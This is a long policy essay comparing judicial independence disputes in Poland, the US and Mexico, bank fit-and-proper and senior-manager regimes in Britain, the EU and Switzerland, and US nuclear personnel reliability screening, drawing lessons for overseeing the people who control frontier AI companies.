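Poland's National Council of the Judiciary proposes judges for the country's president to appoint. The constitution reserves 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges but does not specify who chooses those 15. Other judges chose them until 2018. In December 2017 the governing Law and Justice party used an ordinary law, without needing a constitutional amendment, to give the choice to the lower house of parliament, where it had a majority, and to end the sitting members' terms early.

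The party used a retirement age in a similar way. In 2018 it lowered the age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed about a third of them. The president could exempt individual judges. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to put the judges back while it considered the case, and Poland did so. In June 2019 the court ruled that the change had broken EU law.

Other European rulings had less effect. In November 2019 the same court told Polish judges how to test whether the new council, and a disciplinary chamber whose members the council had proposed, were independent. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, held that the disciplinary chamber was not a tribunal established by law. A year later it found that Poland had wrongly denied Jan Grzęda, a judge on the old council, any chance to challenge in court the early end of his term.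 The EU's court also fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping the chamber in operation. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, but the council kept proposing judges, and more than 2,500 eventually owed it their posts. The European network of judicial councils had excluded it for lack of independence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026).

After Law and Justice lost power in 2023, its opponents could not restore the old system because Karol Nawrocki, a president aligned with the party, vetoed their bill. The government's "plan B" was to keep the 2017 law but promise to respect the judges' wishes, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish parliament pledges to take into account judiciary's picks for council* (2026). Polskie Radio's *Poland's parliament elects judges to key judicial body* (2026) reports that assemblies of judges picked candidates and that the lower house elected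 15 new council members in May 2026, by 235 votes to 18. Law and Justice boycotted the vote. The governing coalition had nominated 13 of the 15.

This is a real improvement, but it depends on a promise that the next majority can ignore. Adam Bodnar, a law professor and former justice minister, writes in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* (2026) that the election may be a milestone but also shows how hard recovery is in a polarised country. The president's representative on the council says it is still an open question whether some of its members were validly elected, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„To nie jest żadna nowa KRS”* (2026). Nawrocki has also rejected 46 judicial nominations and vowed to block judges who question the status of colleagues appointed through the old council, the University of Wisconsin–Madison reports. Parliament has yet to settle what happens to those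 appointees. Dismissing them all would mean removing judges wholesale, as Law and Justice tried to do, but losing parties will go on challenging their rulings if they all stay.

The council's power over retirement, though small, shows how much the choice of its members matters. Polish judges who want to work past 65 need the council's consent. The old council approved 37 such requests in 2025 and refused 66. The new one approved 81 in its first 100 days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). The requests may have differed, but a judge approaching 65 would have had good reason to care what the council thought.

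Poland's present majority has not given up partisan appointments either. In September 2026 parliament elected a man described as the prime minister's "right-hand man" to the constitutional court (Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026)). Parliament elects that court's judges by an ordinary majority, so the government, unlike a German one, did not need the opposition's agreement.

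An AI company that set up a protected safety committee could make the same mistake as the drafters of Poland's constitution. To avoid this, its charter would need to say who chooses the members and let sitting members finish their terms even when the rules change.

### The US Supreme Court: rules without an enforcer

Ethics enforcement at the US Supreme Court is weak because hardly any rules for it existed, not because anyone changed them. A federal statute requires justices to withdraw from a case if someone could reasonably question their impartiality, but each justice decides alone whether that applies, and nobody can appeal the decision. Another statute requires them to disclose gifts. Panels of judges handle litigants' misconduct complaints against other lower federal judges, but this system does not cover the justices.

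In April 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Justice Clarence Thomas had accepted luxury trips from Harlan Crow, a property developer and Republican donor, for two decades without disclosing them. Thomas said colleagues and others had advised him that he did not have to report hospitality from close friends. ProPublica later reported that Justice Samuel Alito had flown to Alaska in 2008 on the private jet of a hedge fund manager whose business later came before the Supreme Court. Alito said he had hardly known the man and had no duty to recuse himself.

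A conflict of interest can also come from a relative. In January 2022 the court let a congressional committee obtain White House documents about the attack on the Capitol. Thomas did not withdraw from the case and was the only justice to record a dissent. Two months later newspapers published text messages in which his wife had urged the White House chief of staff to resist the result of the 2020 election.

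In November 2023 all nine Supreme Court justices signed the court's first code of conduct. It restates many of the duties of lower-court judges but creates no body to hear complaints. Democratic senators asked the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, to refer Justice Clarence Thomas to the Justice Department over gifts he had not disclosed. The Conference declined in January 2025, noting that he had agreed to follow updated disclosure guidance and that its power to refer a justice was uncertain.

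None of this proves that a gift changed a vote. Thomas's opinions were conservative long before most of these trips, and a wealthy friend may simply enjoy his company. But a recusal rule, like the Federal Reserve's ban on individual shares, should work without proof of motive, and it cannot do that if judges decide their own recusals.

The justices have a fair reason for caution. Nobody can replace a justice who withdraws from a case, so each withdrawal raises the chance of a tied vote, and a party could use a weak complaint to try to remove a hostile justice. In 2024 Justice Elena Kagan suggested that the chief justice appoint a panel of experienced lower-court judges to hear complaints. The panel would be independent of Congress and the parties. But lower-court judges might hesitate to criticise people who can overturn their rulings, so retired judges might do better.

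Public pressure has sometimes pushed judges out of office without a formal penalty. Justice Abe Fortas resigned in 1969 after *Life* magazine revealed that he had taken $20,000 from the foundation of a financier under investigation. Members of both parties wanted him to leave. In a more partisan period, a justice whose party controls more than a third of the Senate can usually stay in office.

### Mexico: elections for every judge

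In September 2024 Mexico's governing party, Morena, and its allies amended the constitution so that voters would elect every judge in the country. They had the required two-thirds majorities and followed the prescribed procedure. The amendment ended the terms of all sitting federal judges, about half in 2025 and the rest by 2027. Seven of the eleven Supreme Court justices voted to strike down parts of it, one short of the eight required.

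Supporters of electing judges had serious complaints about the old courts, including nepotism and corruption. They wanted elections to make judges answer to the public instead of to one another.

Politicians still had great influence over the list of candidates. Committees representing the president, Congress and the judiciary screened applicants, and Morena led the first two branches. When the judiciary's committee stopped work to obey a court order, the Senate took over and drew names by lot from the committee's applicants. Candidates needed a law degree with good grades, letters of recommendation and an essay, but no experience as a judge.

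On 1 June 2025 Mexicans voted for 881 federal judges and, in 19 states, many local ones. About 13% of voters took part. For the Supreme Court, they had to choose nine people from 64, without party labels on the ballot. Before the vote, people in many places handed out printed guides showing which candidates to mark, known as *acordeones* (accordions) for the way they folded. All nine winners appeared on such guides. Electoral law forbade parties to campaign for candidates, but investigators could not easily trace who had printed the guides. The electoral tribunal rejected a proposal to annul the Supreme Court vote. Observers from the Organization of American States advised other countries in the region not to copy the system.

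Low turnout does not by itself make an election unfair, but it made the guides more powerful, because a well-organised group needs far fewer votes to win when 87% of people stay at home. Even conscientious voters could not have studied dozens of unfamiliar candidates for each court. American voters also know little about their judges, but they usually choose only a few at a time, most of them already in office.

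The amendment also set up a disciplinary tribunal of five members, elected on the same day, whose decisions judges cannot appeal. A judge who offended the dominant party could therefore face a tribunal elected with the help of the same guides. Melton and Ginsburg found that rules on selection and removal matter most in combination. Mexico adopted written rules on both, but those rules gave one political movement influence over who becomes a judge and who is removed.

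### Which rules suit the people who control AI

Protecting judges from dismissal is tolerable, even though some may turn out to be bad, because higher courts can correct most of their mistakes. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model once its weights are public. Strong protection from dismissal therefore suits people who can delay a release much better than it suits executives who can order one. A mistaken delay also does harm, especially if the model would have helped doctors or people defending computer systems, but the company can usually end the delay the following month.

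*Judicial Independence in Excess* (Carrington and Cramton, 2009) argues that independence is indispensable for judges who apply existing law, but less appropriate for people who make new rules, who should be accountable to those they govern. By this standard, as by Tucker's, a committee member who checks whether a model passed a published test has a better claim to independence than a chief executive who decides how much risk the public should bear.

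Recusal also suits the overseers of an AI company better than its executives. A chief executive with a large shareholding has a financial interest in almost every release, and could not do the job while withdrawing from all of them. Members of a safety committee or a trust can be free of such interests most of the time. When a member does have one, someone else should decide whether that member must step aside, and the company should have named a substitute in advance. On the US Supreme Court, justices decide for themselves whether to step aside, and nobody replaces those who do.

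A safety committee could be appointed by England's method, in which selectors recommend one candidate for each vacancy. People who understand the subject would choose the candidate, and the board would keep a limited right of refusal. Because the field is small, many qualified candidates will have worked for the company or a rival, so the selectors would need strict rules about candidates' past and future jobs. Election by the general public would work poorly, because voters would know even less about AI safety specialists than Mexicans knew about their judges.

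Courts wait for someone to bring them a case, one judicial practice that AI overseers should not copy. Management has little reason to report its worst problems to a safety committee, and members of the public who might complain do not know what the company is building. The committee needs the power to open an inquiry without being asked, to question staff in private and to see test results before management summarises them.

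Publishing the reasons for a decision is harder for a company than for a court, because a full explanation might teach attackers how to misuse a model. The committee and the chief executive could still write down their reasons before each release, show them immediately to a small group of outside reviewers with no stake in the company, and publish an edited version later. A written record also makes it harder to invent a better reason after an accident.

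Courts can prevent irreversible harm by freezing a situation until they have heard the case. The EU's court did this when it ordered Poland to reinstate its Supreme Court judges while it considered the retirement law. If it had waited, new judges would have filled the seats. An AI company could similarly let its safety committee hold a release for, say, 30 days while an outside panel reviewed the committee's objection. At the end, as in De Mooy's proposal for government reviews, the panel would have to either extend the hold with written reasons or let the release go ahead. Each weak objection would delay a release by a month, but the panel's decisions would soon show whether the committee was raising weak objections.

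## Bank executives: fit-and-proper tests and personal responsibility

Bank executives work for private companies, as most controllers of frontier AI do, but in many countries a regulator must approve anyone before they can run a large bank. The regulator applies a fit-and-proper test, which checks a person's honesty, competence and finances before or while they hold a senior post. Governments intervene because a failed bank hurts many people who own no shares in it. Britain's cash outlay on bank rescues in the last financial crisis peaked at £133 billion, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013).

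Britain is a useful case because it has tried two systems. The first relied mainly on checking people before they took a post. The second, which began in 2016, also records what each executive is responsible for.

### The approved persons system

From 2001 a British bank needed approval from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, before appointing anyone to a senior post. The FSA considered whether the candidate had enough experience for the job, and whether they had a record of dishonesty or any debts or bankruptcies that might cause trouble. Once approved, a manager had to follow general principles, such as using due skill, care and diligence.

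The FSA could fine an approved person for misconduct. It could also ban anyone who was not fit and proper, either from one kind of work or from all regulated work, as it explained in its 2012 notice on the banker Peter Cummings. The law set a deadline for starting a misconduct case but not for imposing a ban, because a ban depended on whether the person was currently suitable.

### HBOS and the one executive who was punished

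HBOS, created in 2001 when Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland, lent heavily to property companies and funded much of this with short-term loans. In 2008 its lenders stopped renewing those loans and it nearly collapsed. The government hurried through a rescue by Lloyds TSB and put in public money.

The FSA fined Cummings, who had run HBOS's corporate lending division, £500,000 and banned him from senior posts for expanding aggressively without suitable controls. According to *Banker who left HBOS needing bailout is fined £500,000* (Moore, 2012), this was the FSA's largest fine yet for management failings, and no other HBOS executive faced any sanction. The FSA accepted that Cummings had not broken its rules deliberately or recklessly, that some of the problems began before his appointment, and that executives had made the critical decisions collectively (Mortgage Soup, *Half a million pound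 fine for former HBOS director*).

Cummings was easier to punish than his superiors because he ran one division and the FSA could connect him to particular loans. A chief executive could reply that the whole board had approved the strategy and other people had carried it out. Fault for a particular failure was therefore harder to prove against people who controlled more of the bank.

In *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* (2015), the barrister Andrew Green found that the FSA had acted unreasonably in investigating no individual other than Cummings. He recommended that the two regulators that had replaced the FSA in 2013 consider investigating other former HBOS managers. These are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which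 checks that banks are financially sound.

The FCA explained that the new regulators could not consider fines because the deadline for misconduct cases had passed. They could still consider bans, but closed their investigations in 2022, 14 years after the rescue, without banning anyone.

The FSA's supervision before the crisis had also been weak. According to Financial Reporter's *HBOS report*, a review by the FSA's successors found that it had relied too much on the competence of HBOS's senior managers without testing that competence enough. The FSA may have trusted those managers more because it had approved them.

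### Paul Flowers and the Co-operative Bank

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and local councillor, became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. His only banking experience was a few years as a junior employee in his youth. Before approving him, the FSA noticed this in an interview and wanted the bank to have two deputy chairs who knew finance.

In 2013 the bank revealed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. That November Flowers told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it had about £47 billion. Many of the losses came from loans the bank had acquired through a merger in 2009, before he was chair, so an expert chair might not have prevented them, but would have been more likely to understand the reports and ask about the loans earlier.

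The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the approval process a "narrow box-ticking exercise", according to COVER's *Approved Person Regime inadequate says report*. That criticism is fair of the system as a whole but doesn't quite fit the Flowers case, because the FSA found the weakness and decided that other people could make up for it. The committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, thought the case had exposed "fundamental flaws" in the regime (Professional Adviser's *Tyrie calls FCA scrap approved persons regime advisers*).

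The FCA eventually banned Flowers in 2018 for using his work phone to call a premium-rate chat line and his work email for sexually explicit messages and discussions of illegal drugs, not for how he had supervised the bank.

### The regime that began in 2016

Tyrie had also led the commission behind *Changing banking for good*. Parliament set up the commission in 2012 after banks' staff were caught manipulating LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. The commission concluded that the old system had given a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals". It did not cover the jobs of many people involved in the scandal. Senior bankers had escaped blame by saying they did not know what was going on or that everyone had decided together.

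The government accepted most of this. In December 2013 it asked the House of Commons to support amendments based on the commission's work, as Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013) records. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. The table shows the regime's main parts in its early years.

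| Part | What it requires | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A regulator must agree before the person starts, and has three months to decide | Senior managers |
| Statement of responsibilities | The bank files a document saying which parts of the business the person answers for | Senior managers |
| Duty of responsibility | The person must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in that area | Senior managers |
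| Certification | The bank itself must confirm every year that the person is fit and proper | Other staff who could do significant harm |
| References | A new employer must ask past employers about the person's conduct over six years | Senior managers and certified staff |
| Delayed bonuses | The bank pays part of a bonus over several years and can cancel or reclaim it | Senior managers and others who take large risks |
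| Criminal offence | Up to seven years in prison for a decision that causes a bank to fail | Senior managers |

The statement of responsibilities was the main response to the failures at HBOS. Under the old system, investigators had to work out after a failure who had been in charge of what. Now the bank has to tell regulators in advance, and executives know what they are responsible for. They can still delegate work. The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* accepted that large organisations need delegation, but argued that it must not dilute the responsibility of the people at the top.

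References are meant to help banks identify applicants who left another bank under suspicion. A bank is not allowed to keep serious misconduct secret in exchange for a quiet resignation. If it discovers misconduct after giving a reference, it may have to correct the reference.

Banks must delay paying part of senior managers' bonuses because bad loans can look profitable for years. When the new rules began, senior managers had to wait between three and seven years for the delayed part, though the commission had wanted some bonuses held back for up to ten. Banks could also reclaim bonuses for up to seven years after paying them, or ten if an investigation was under way. In October 2025, regulators cut the waiting period for senior managers to four years.

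The criminal offence is narrow. A prosecutor must show that the executive knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, that the executive's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the decision did cause the failure. A reckless decision that does not cause the bank to fail is therefore not covered. The offence might not cover a case like HBOS either, because the law defines failure as insolvency or certain official rescues, and another bank acquired HBOS through a merger. Nobody has yet been prosecuted for the offence.

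### Who has to prove what

The commission wanted to go further. Once regulators had successfully acted against a bank, the senior managers responsible would have faced possible sanctions unless they could prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failing. Parliament wrote a version of this into the 2013 law.

Bankers and their lawyers objected strongly. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether the idea might conflict with the presumption of innocence if prosecutors brought criminal charges over the same events. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop the rule, and a new law replaced it in 2016, before regulators had used the old rule against anyone.

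Regulators now have to prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. They need to show only that each of these is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal court.

One argument for making executives prove that they took care is that they know what warnings they received and what they did about them, while a regulator arriving years later has only the records. But a careful executive can also lack records. A manager who settled a problem in a ten-minute conversation in 2017 might lose their career because nobody wrote it down and the other person has since died. Executives who feared this would write far more memos to protect themselves, but would not necessarily run the bank more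 safely.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If the regulator bears it, an executive can benefit from keeping few records. The statement of responsibilities largely establishes who was in charge, but not whether that person acted reasonably. Requiring executives to record the reasons for their most important decisions would help regulators judge this without making executives prove their innocence.

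### Refusals and enforcement cases

Regulators rarely issue a formal refusal. When they have doubts, they usually tell the bank, which withdraws the application to spare the candidate a refusal. The number of refusals therefore understates the effect of the test, while the number of withdrawals may overstate it, because some candidates withdraw after taking another job. Neither figure includes people whom a bank never put forward because it expected them to fail, and they may be the largest group.

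The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, illustrates the reasonable-steps test. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and left many customers unable to use their accounts. Abarca was responsible for the bank's dealings with the company that built and ran the system. The PRA fined him £81,620 in 2023 because he had relied on that company's assurances without properly checking that it and its own suppliers were ready. He had not caused the fault, but the bank's documents made him responsible for checking.

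The fine was small compared with TSB's own penalty of £48.65 million, and it was based on a conduct rule about reasonable steps, not on the separate statutory duty of responsibility. The case also concerned a single project with a clear owner, so it gives little idea of how regulators would deal with a chief executive whose whole strategy was wrong.

### Jes Staley

The most prominent person sanctioned under the new regime is Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired, although the bank was treating the letter as a whistleblower's complaint. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 but let him keep his job.

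The second case concerned Staley's friendship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. When the FCA asked Barclays about it in 2019, Staley approved a reply that denied the two men were close and misstated when they had last been in contact. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. Staley left Barclays in November 2021, and in 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million.

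Staley appealed to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to regulators' decisions, and the tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) explains that the tribunal found Staley knew the letter was inaccurate and had recklessly misled the regulator. He had broken the rules on integrity, on openness with regulators and on telling them what they would reasonably expect to know. The judge reduced the fine by 40%, to about £1.1 million, according to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025).

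The regime worked in this case, though slowly. It punished the chief executive of a very large bank, gave him a full hearing before an independent judge and kept him from taking another senior post. But the FCA could compare a letter he had approved with emails that contradicted it, and most management failures leave no such documents. Staley had passed the entry test under the old system, and the new regime took over existing executives without reassessing them, though no entry test in 2015 could have caught a misleading letter written in 2019.

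### What people think of the regime and what it has changed

Most of the praise for the British regime is opinion. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says it has been widely hailed as a success and notes that other countries have copied it. In a PRA review published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. This deserves some weight, because firms had been paying for the regime for years and might be expected to complain. But they were answering their own regulator, and managers are not neutral judges of their own behaviour.

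It is much harder to show that the regime made banks safer. Nearly every British bank came under it on the same day, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Banks also had to hold more capital than before the crisis, and the largest had to separate their ordinary banking from riskier trading. If British banks took fewer risks after 2016, any of these changes could be the reason.

Better evidence on personal responsibility comes from nineteenth-century New England, where new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. A bank manager who married after such a law passed had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married before. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks run by the better-protected managers borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

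This measured effect on banks' behaviour supports the idea that bankers take more care when their own wealth is at stake. But those managers faced losing household property as soon as their bank collapsed. A modern executive might be fined several years later, often much less than a year's pay, so the British regime probably has a weaker effect.

### Complaints about cost and delay

The industry's main complaint is about certification. In responses summarised in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms described thousands of yearly assessments that took up the time of managers and personnel staff. Several thought the certificate had become a formality. Firms also had to update statements of responsibilities for small changes, such as a temporary stand-in. Some wanted to stop reporting minor breaches of conduct rules because they could not tell what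 regulators did with the information.

They also complained about slow approvals, and some reported that personal liability put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. The complaint about delay is weaker now. The FCA (2026) reports in its latest quarterly figures that it decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98%. If having to answer for their own decisions deters some candidates, that may also be a sign that the regime is working.

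The government promised in July 2025 to help halve the regime's burden. Fifty-eight organisations and individuals responded to its consultation, many of them financial firms or their trade associations, and most supported the changes. A minority warned that standards would become less consistent, and that a company's headquarters might press its British subsidiary to appoint unsuitable people if no regulator had to approve them first. The campaign group Transparency Task Force argued in its *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) that Parliament should strengthen the regime, because the country had learned from the 2008 crisis to value the protection it gives.

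The regulators made modest changes to their rules in April 2026 and proposed much larger ones on 22 October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms would no longer have to certify about 139,000 people, though they would still have to check that staff were competent and suitable. The FCA expects savings of £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what firms spend on complying with the regime. That implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year.

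Firms would only need to notify regulators of appointments to some senior posts, after doing their own checks. Norman (2026), in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*, describes these as non-executive roles and reports that core executives would still need advance approval. People in the notified posts would remain subject to the duty of responsibility and the conduct rules.

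The plan's proposal to drop yearly certificates seems reasonable if they are a formality, because banks would still have a duty to employ suitable people. Ending prior approval is harder to defend. A regulator that hears about a bad appointment afterwards has to remove someone already in the post, which takes more evidence and time than raising concerns privately beforehand. Flowers was a non-executive chair, and his was the kind of appointment that did most to discredit the old system. If the final rules let banks merely notify regulators of a new chair, the test would no longer apply before such appointments.

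The FCA accepts that the change would leave it with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers have warned that it could let in unsuitable people (Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*). The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and hope to bring in the new rules later that year. Some of the changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which was before the House of Commons in late November.

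### How the European Central Bank assesses directors

Since 2014, the European Central Bank has assessed the directors of the largest banks in the euro countries, more than a hundred banks. It considers each person's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time. It also asks whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs, so a director who knows little about computer security may be acceptable if a colleague knows a lot.

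The FSA used similar reasoning when it approved Flowers with two experienced deputies. The ECB's published guide makes such approvals harder for the most important posts. The ECB normally expects a chair or chief executive to have ten years of relevant experience, and it examines anyone with less experience more closely. It can still approve them, but somebody must explain why an inexperienced person should lead the board. Such a rule can also favour insiders who share one another's assumptions.

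National laws long differed on whether directors could start work before the ECB had assessed them. Where they could, a negative decision was much more disruptive. Under EU rules that apply from January 2026, large banks must apply at least 30 working days before an executive director or chair takes up the post. The same rules require banks to write down each senior manager's duties, in a document similar to Britain's statement of responsibilities. The EU adopted this requirement while Britain was planning to remove the detailed requirements for its own statements from statute and leave them to regulators.

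The ECB can also remove a director who no longer meets the standard. It generally cannot fine individuals itself and must ask national authorities to open a case, so a director's penalties depend partly on the country.

### Switzerland and Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had years of scandals and losses before it collapsed in March 2023 and the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. Switzerland already had a fit-and-proper test. Its banking law required senior managers to offer a guarantee of proper business conduct, and the supervisor, FINMA, could object to an appointment. But banks did not have to file documents showing which executive was responsible for what, and FINMA had no power to fine anyone.

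According to FINMA's December 2023 review, the regulator completed eleven enforcement proceedings against Credit Suisse between 2012 and the bank's collapse, but only three against individuals. FINMA could ban a person from the industry for up to five years, but it first had to show that the person was responsible for a serious breach, which was difficult in a bank with overlapping committees and frequent changes of management. FINMA used the review to ask for a senior managers regime and the power to impose fines, and the Swiss government proposed such a regime in June 2025.

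The supervisor had an interest in blaming its lack of powers, because others were accusing it of lacking resolve. There is also evidence that a British-style regime would not have been enough. Clear responsibilities make it easier to identify who was responsible for a loss, but they don't guarantee that this person will foresee it. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost more than $5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on shares, could not pay its debts. The bank had made many of its trades with Archegos through its British companies, whose senior managers had been subject to the British regime for five years. The PRA fined the companies £87 million in 2023 for poor risk management.

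### What a fit-and-proper test can detect

A fit-and-proper test is good at finding documented problems. Criminal convictions, bankruptcies, earlier bans and dismissals for misconduct leave records, and references from previous employers make them harder to hide. A CV shows inexperience. A candidate's investments, family ties and other jobs can reveal a conflict of interest if the candidate declares them honestly.

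Poor judgement under new conditions is much harder to detect. Cummings had spent his career at Bank of Scotland and would have passed almost any test of experience. Andy Hornby, the last chief executive of HBOS, had come top of his class at Harvard Business School. Their records looked good partly because property prices had risen for years, and in a rising market a reckless lender can earn as much as a skilled one. The regulator judging them had been through the same boom and also underestimated the bank's risks.

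Interviews help a little. A regulator can ask a candidate what would make them stop a profitable business, or describe a crisis and ask what they would do first. The answers reveal ignorance more reliably than weakness, because a candidate can answer bravely and still give way later to a chief executive or a group of investors.

A regulator could instead judge people by how they behave in the post. British regulators can already approve a senior manager for a limited time or with conditions, but a bank cannot apply for this directly. Regulators have to impose it through formal notices, which can embarrass the candidate, so they seldom do. The Treasury plans to let banks apply for limited approvals, mainly to make temporary appointments easier. Regulators could also use them for a candidate whose good record comes from different circumstances, approving the person for two years and then examining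 the decisions they made.

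## Screening people for dangerous traits: nuclear crews and proposals for AI

Financial regulators mostly check a banker's record. The American armed forces go much further with people who handle nuclear weapons, examining their health, debts, drinking and state of mind, and they keep checking for as long as those people hold the job. Some researchers want similar screening to keep people with dangerous personalities away from advanced AI.

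### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Personnel Reliability Program covers pilots, missile crews, commanders, many guards and some crane operators. The Energy Department runs a closely related program, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025). The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last changed in 2022.

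Before a candidate starts work, a certifying official reads their personnel file, confirms that they have the necessary security clearance and interviews them in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the candidate must take drug tests. The official then makes an "overall common sense judgment" about whether the person is reliable, without using a pass mark.

After that, the official must observe the person frequently. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police and credit records, and investigators repeat the security check every five years. Members must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Two people with only interim certification may not form a two-person team.

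An official who has doubts about a member can suspend them without starting permanent removal. A suspension lasts up to three months at first and a year at most, which suits someone taking strong painkillers or going through a divorce. If a member no longer meets the standard, the official decertifies them and gives written reasons within 15 working days. A second official must approve the decision. The head of the military service or agency can later reinstate the person if the problem is resolved.

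Boards of AI companies could make more use of suspension. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had a colleague's long memo about Sam Altman's conduct and dismissed him without suspending him first. Staff might have resisted a suspension too, but it would have been easier to defend while someone independent checked the memo.

### Removals and lapses

In the mid-1970s the program covered about 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 a year, or roughly 4%. Drug use was one of the most common reasons. The military services must still report their removals to the Defense Department every year, but most of the published totals date from the Cold War.

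All of those 5,000 people had passed the first screening, so a check only at the time of appointment would have missed them. Some had probably hidden a problem, and others developed one later.

The continuing checks miss people too, and reports by colleagues are of little use when the colleagues are involved in the misconduct. In 2015 and 2016 a group of airmen at a nuclear missile base in Wyoming used LSD together while off duty. The program's rules exclude anyone who has ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, but the military had dropped LSD from its standard drug tests years earlier. In 2014 the Air Force implicated nearly 100 Montana missile officers in cheating on proficiency tests, which investigators discovered only because they were looking into drug use.

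Senior officers have also caused trouble. In October 2013 the Air Force dismissed Major General Michael Carey, who commanded its land-based nuclear missiles, over heavy drinking and rude behaviour on an official trip to Moscow. The same week, the Navy removed the second-in-command of all American nuclear forces, who was under investigation for using counterfeit gambling chips.

Reliable people also make mistakes. In 2007 airmen loaded six missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana, and it took about 36 hours for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing.

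After the scandals of 2013 and 2014, the defence secretary ordered reviews of the nuclear forces. Their recommendations had 247 parts, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The Air Force also changed its reliability rules.

No American crew has launched a nuclear weapon without authorization. It is hard to know how much screening contributed to this, because coded locks and the rule that two people must act together would also have stopped most attempts.

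### Major Hering's question

The program applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A democratic reason for leaving the president out is that an officer who could declare the president unreliable could overturn an election. Everyone qualified to run the test also works for the president.

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, a decorated rescue pilot and Vietnam veteran, was training to be a missile launch officer. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The codes sent with an order prove only that it is genuine, not that the person who gave it is sane. The Air Force took him off the course and argued that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. A board found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

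The Air Force had a point, because nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that crews will fire, and two officers underground cannot examine a president. That is a reason to put the check closer to the president, which the United States has never really done. The Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but they would need time to consult one another, and a president may have only minutes to decide on a launch. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, though he had no clear legal authority to do so.

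The program's standards still include "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and a member can be removed solely because an official has lost confidence in them. These rules suit people whose job is to carry out orders, but they would harm an AI company's safety committee, whose members are there to ask questions like the one that ended Hering's career.

### Proposals to keep malevolent people from power

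Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with the people who give the orders. They focus on four traits:

- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and, often, impulsiveness.
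- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Many people have these traits to a slight degree. Althaus and Baumann worry about extreme cases, in which they include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people are unusually keen to gain power and, once they have it, more willing to take risks and make threats. If they ran an AI project, they would be more likely to ignore warning signs. With advanced enough technology, a dictator of this kind might never lose power.

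Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop manipulation-proof tests for these traits, and they want voters and companies to expect leaders to take them. They compare such tests to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators may interview a candidate's former spouses and neighbours. Most people would find such interviews intolerable for a routine job but accept them when the stakes are high.

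They describe the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader dangers, such as great-power war, as fairly weak. They accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly shaped history more than leaders' personalities have. Historians may also notice cruelty or vanity more readily in leaders who did great harm.

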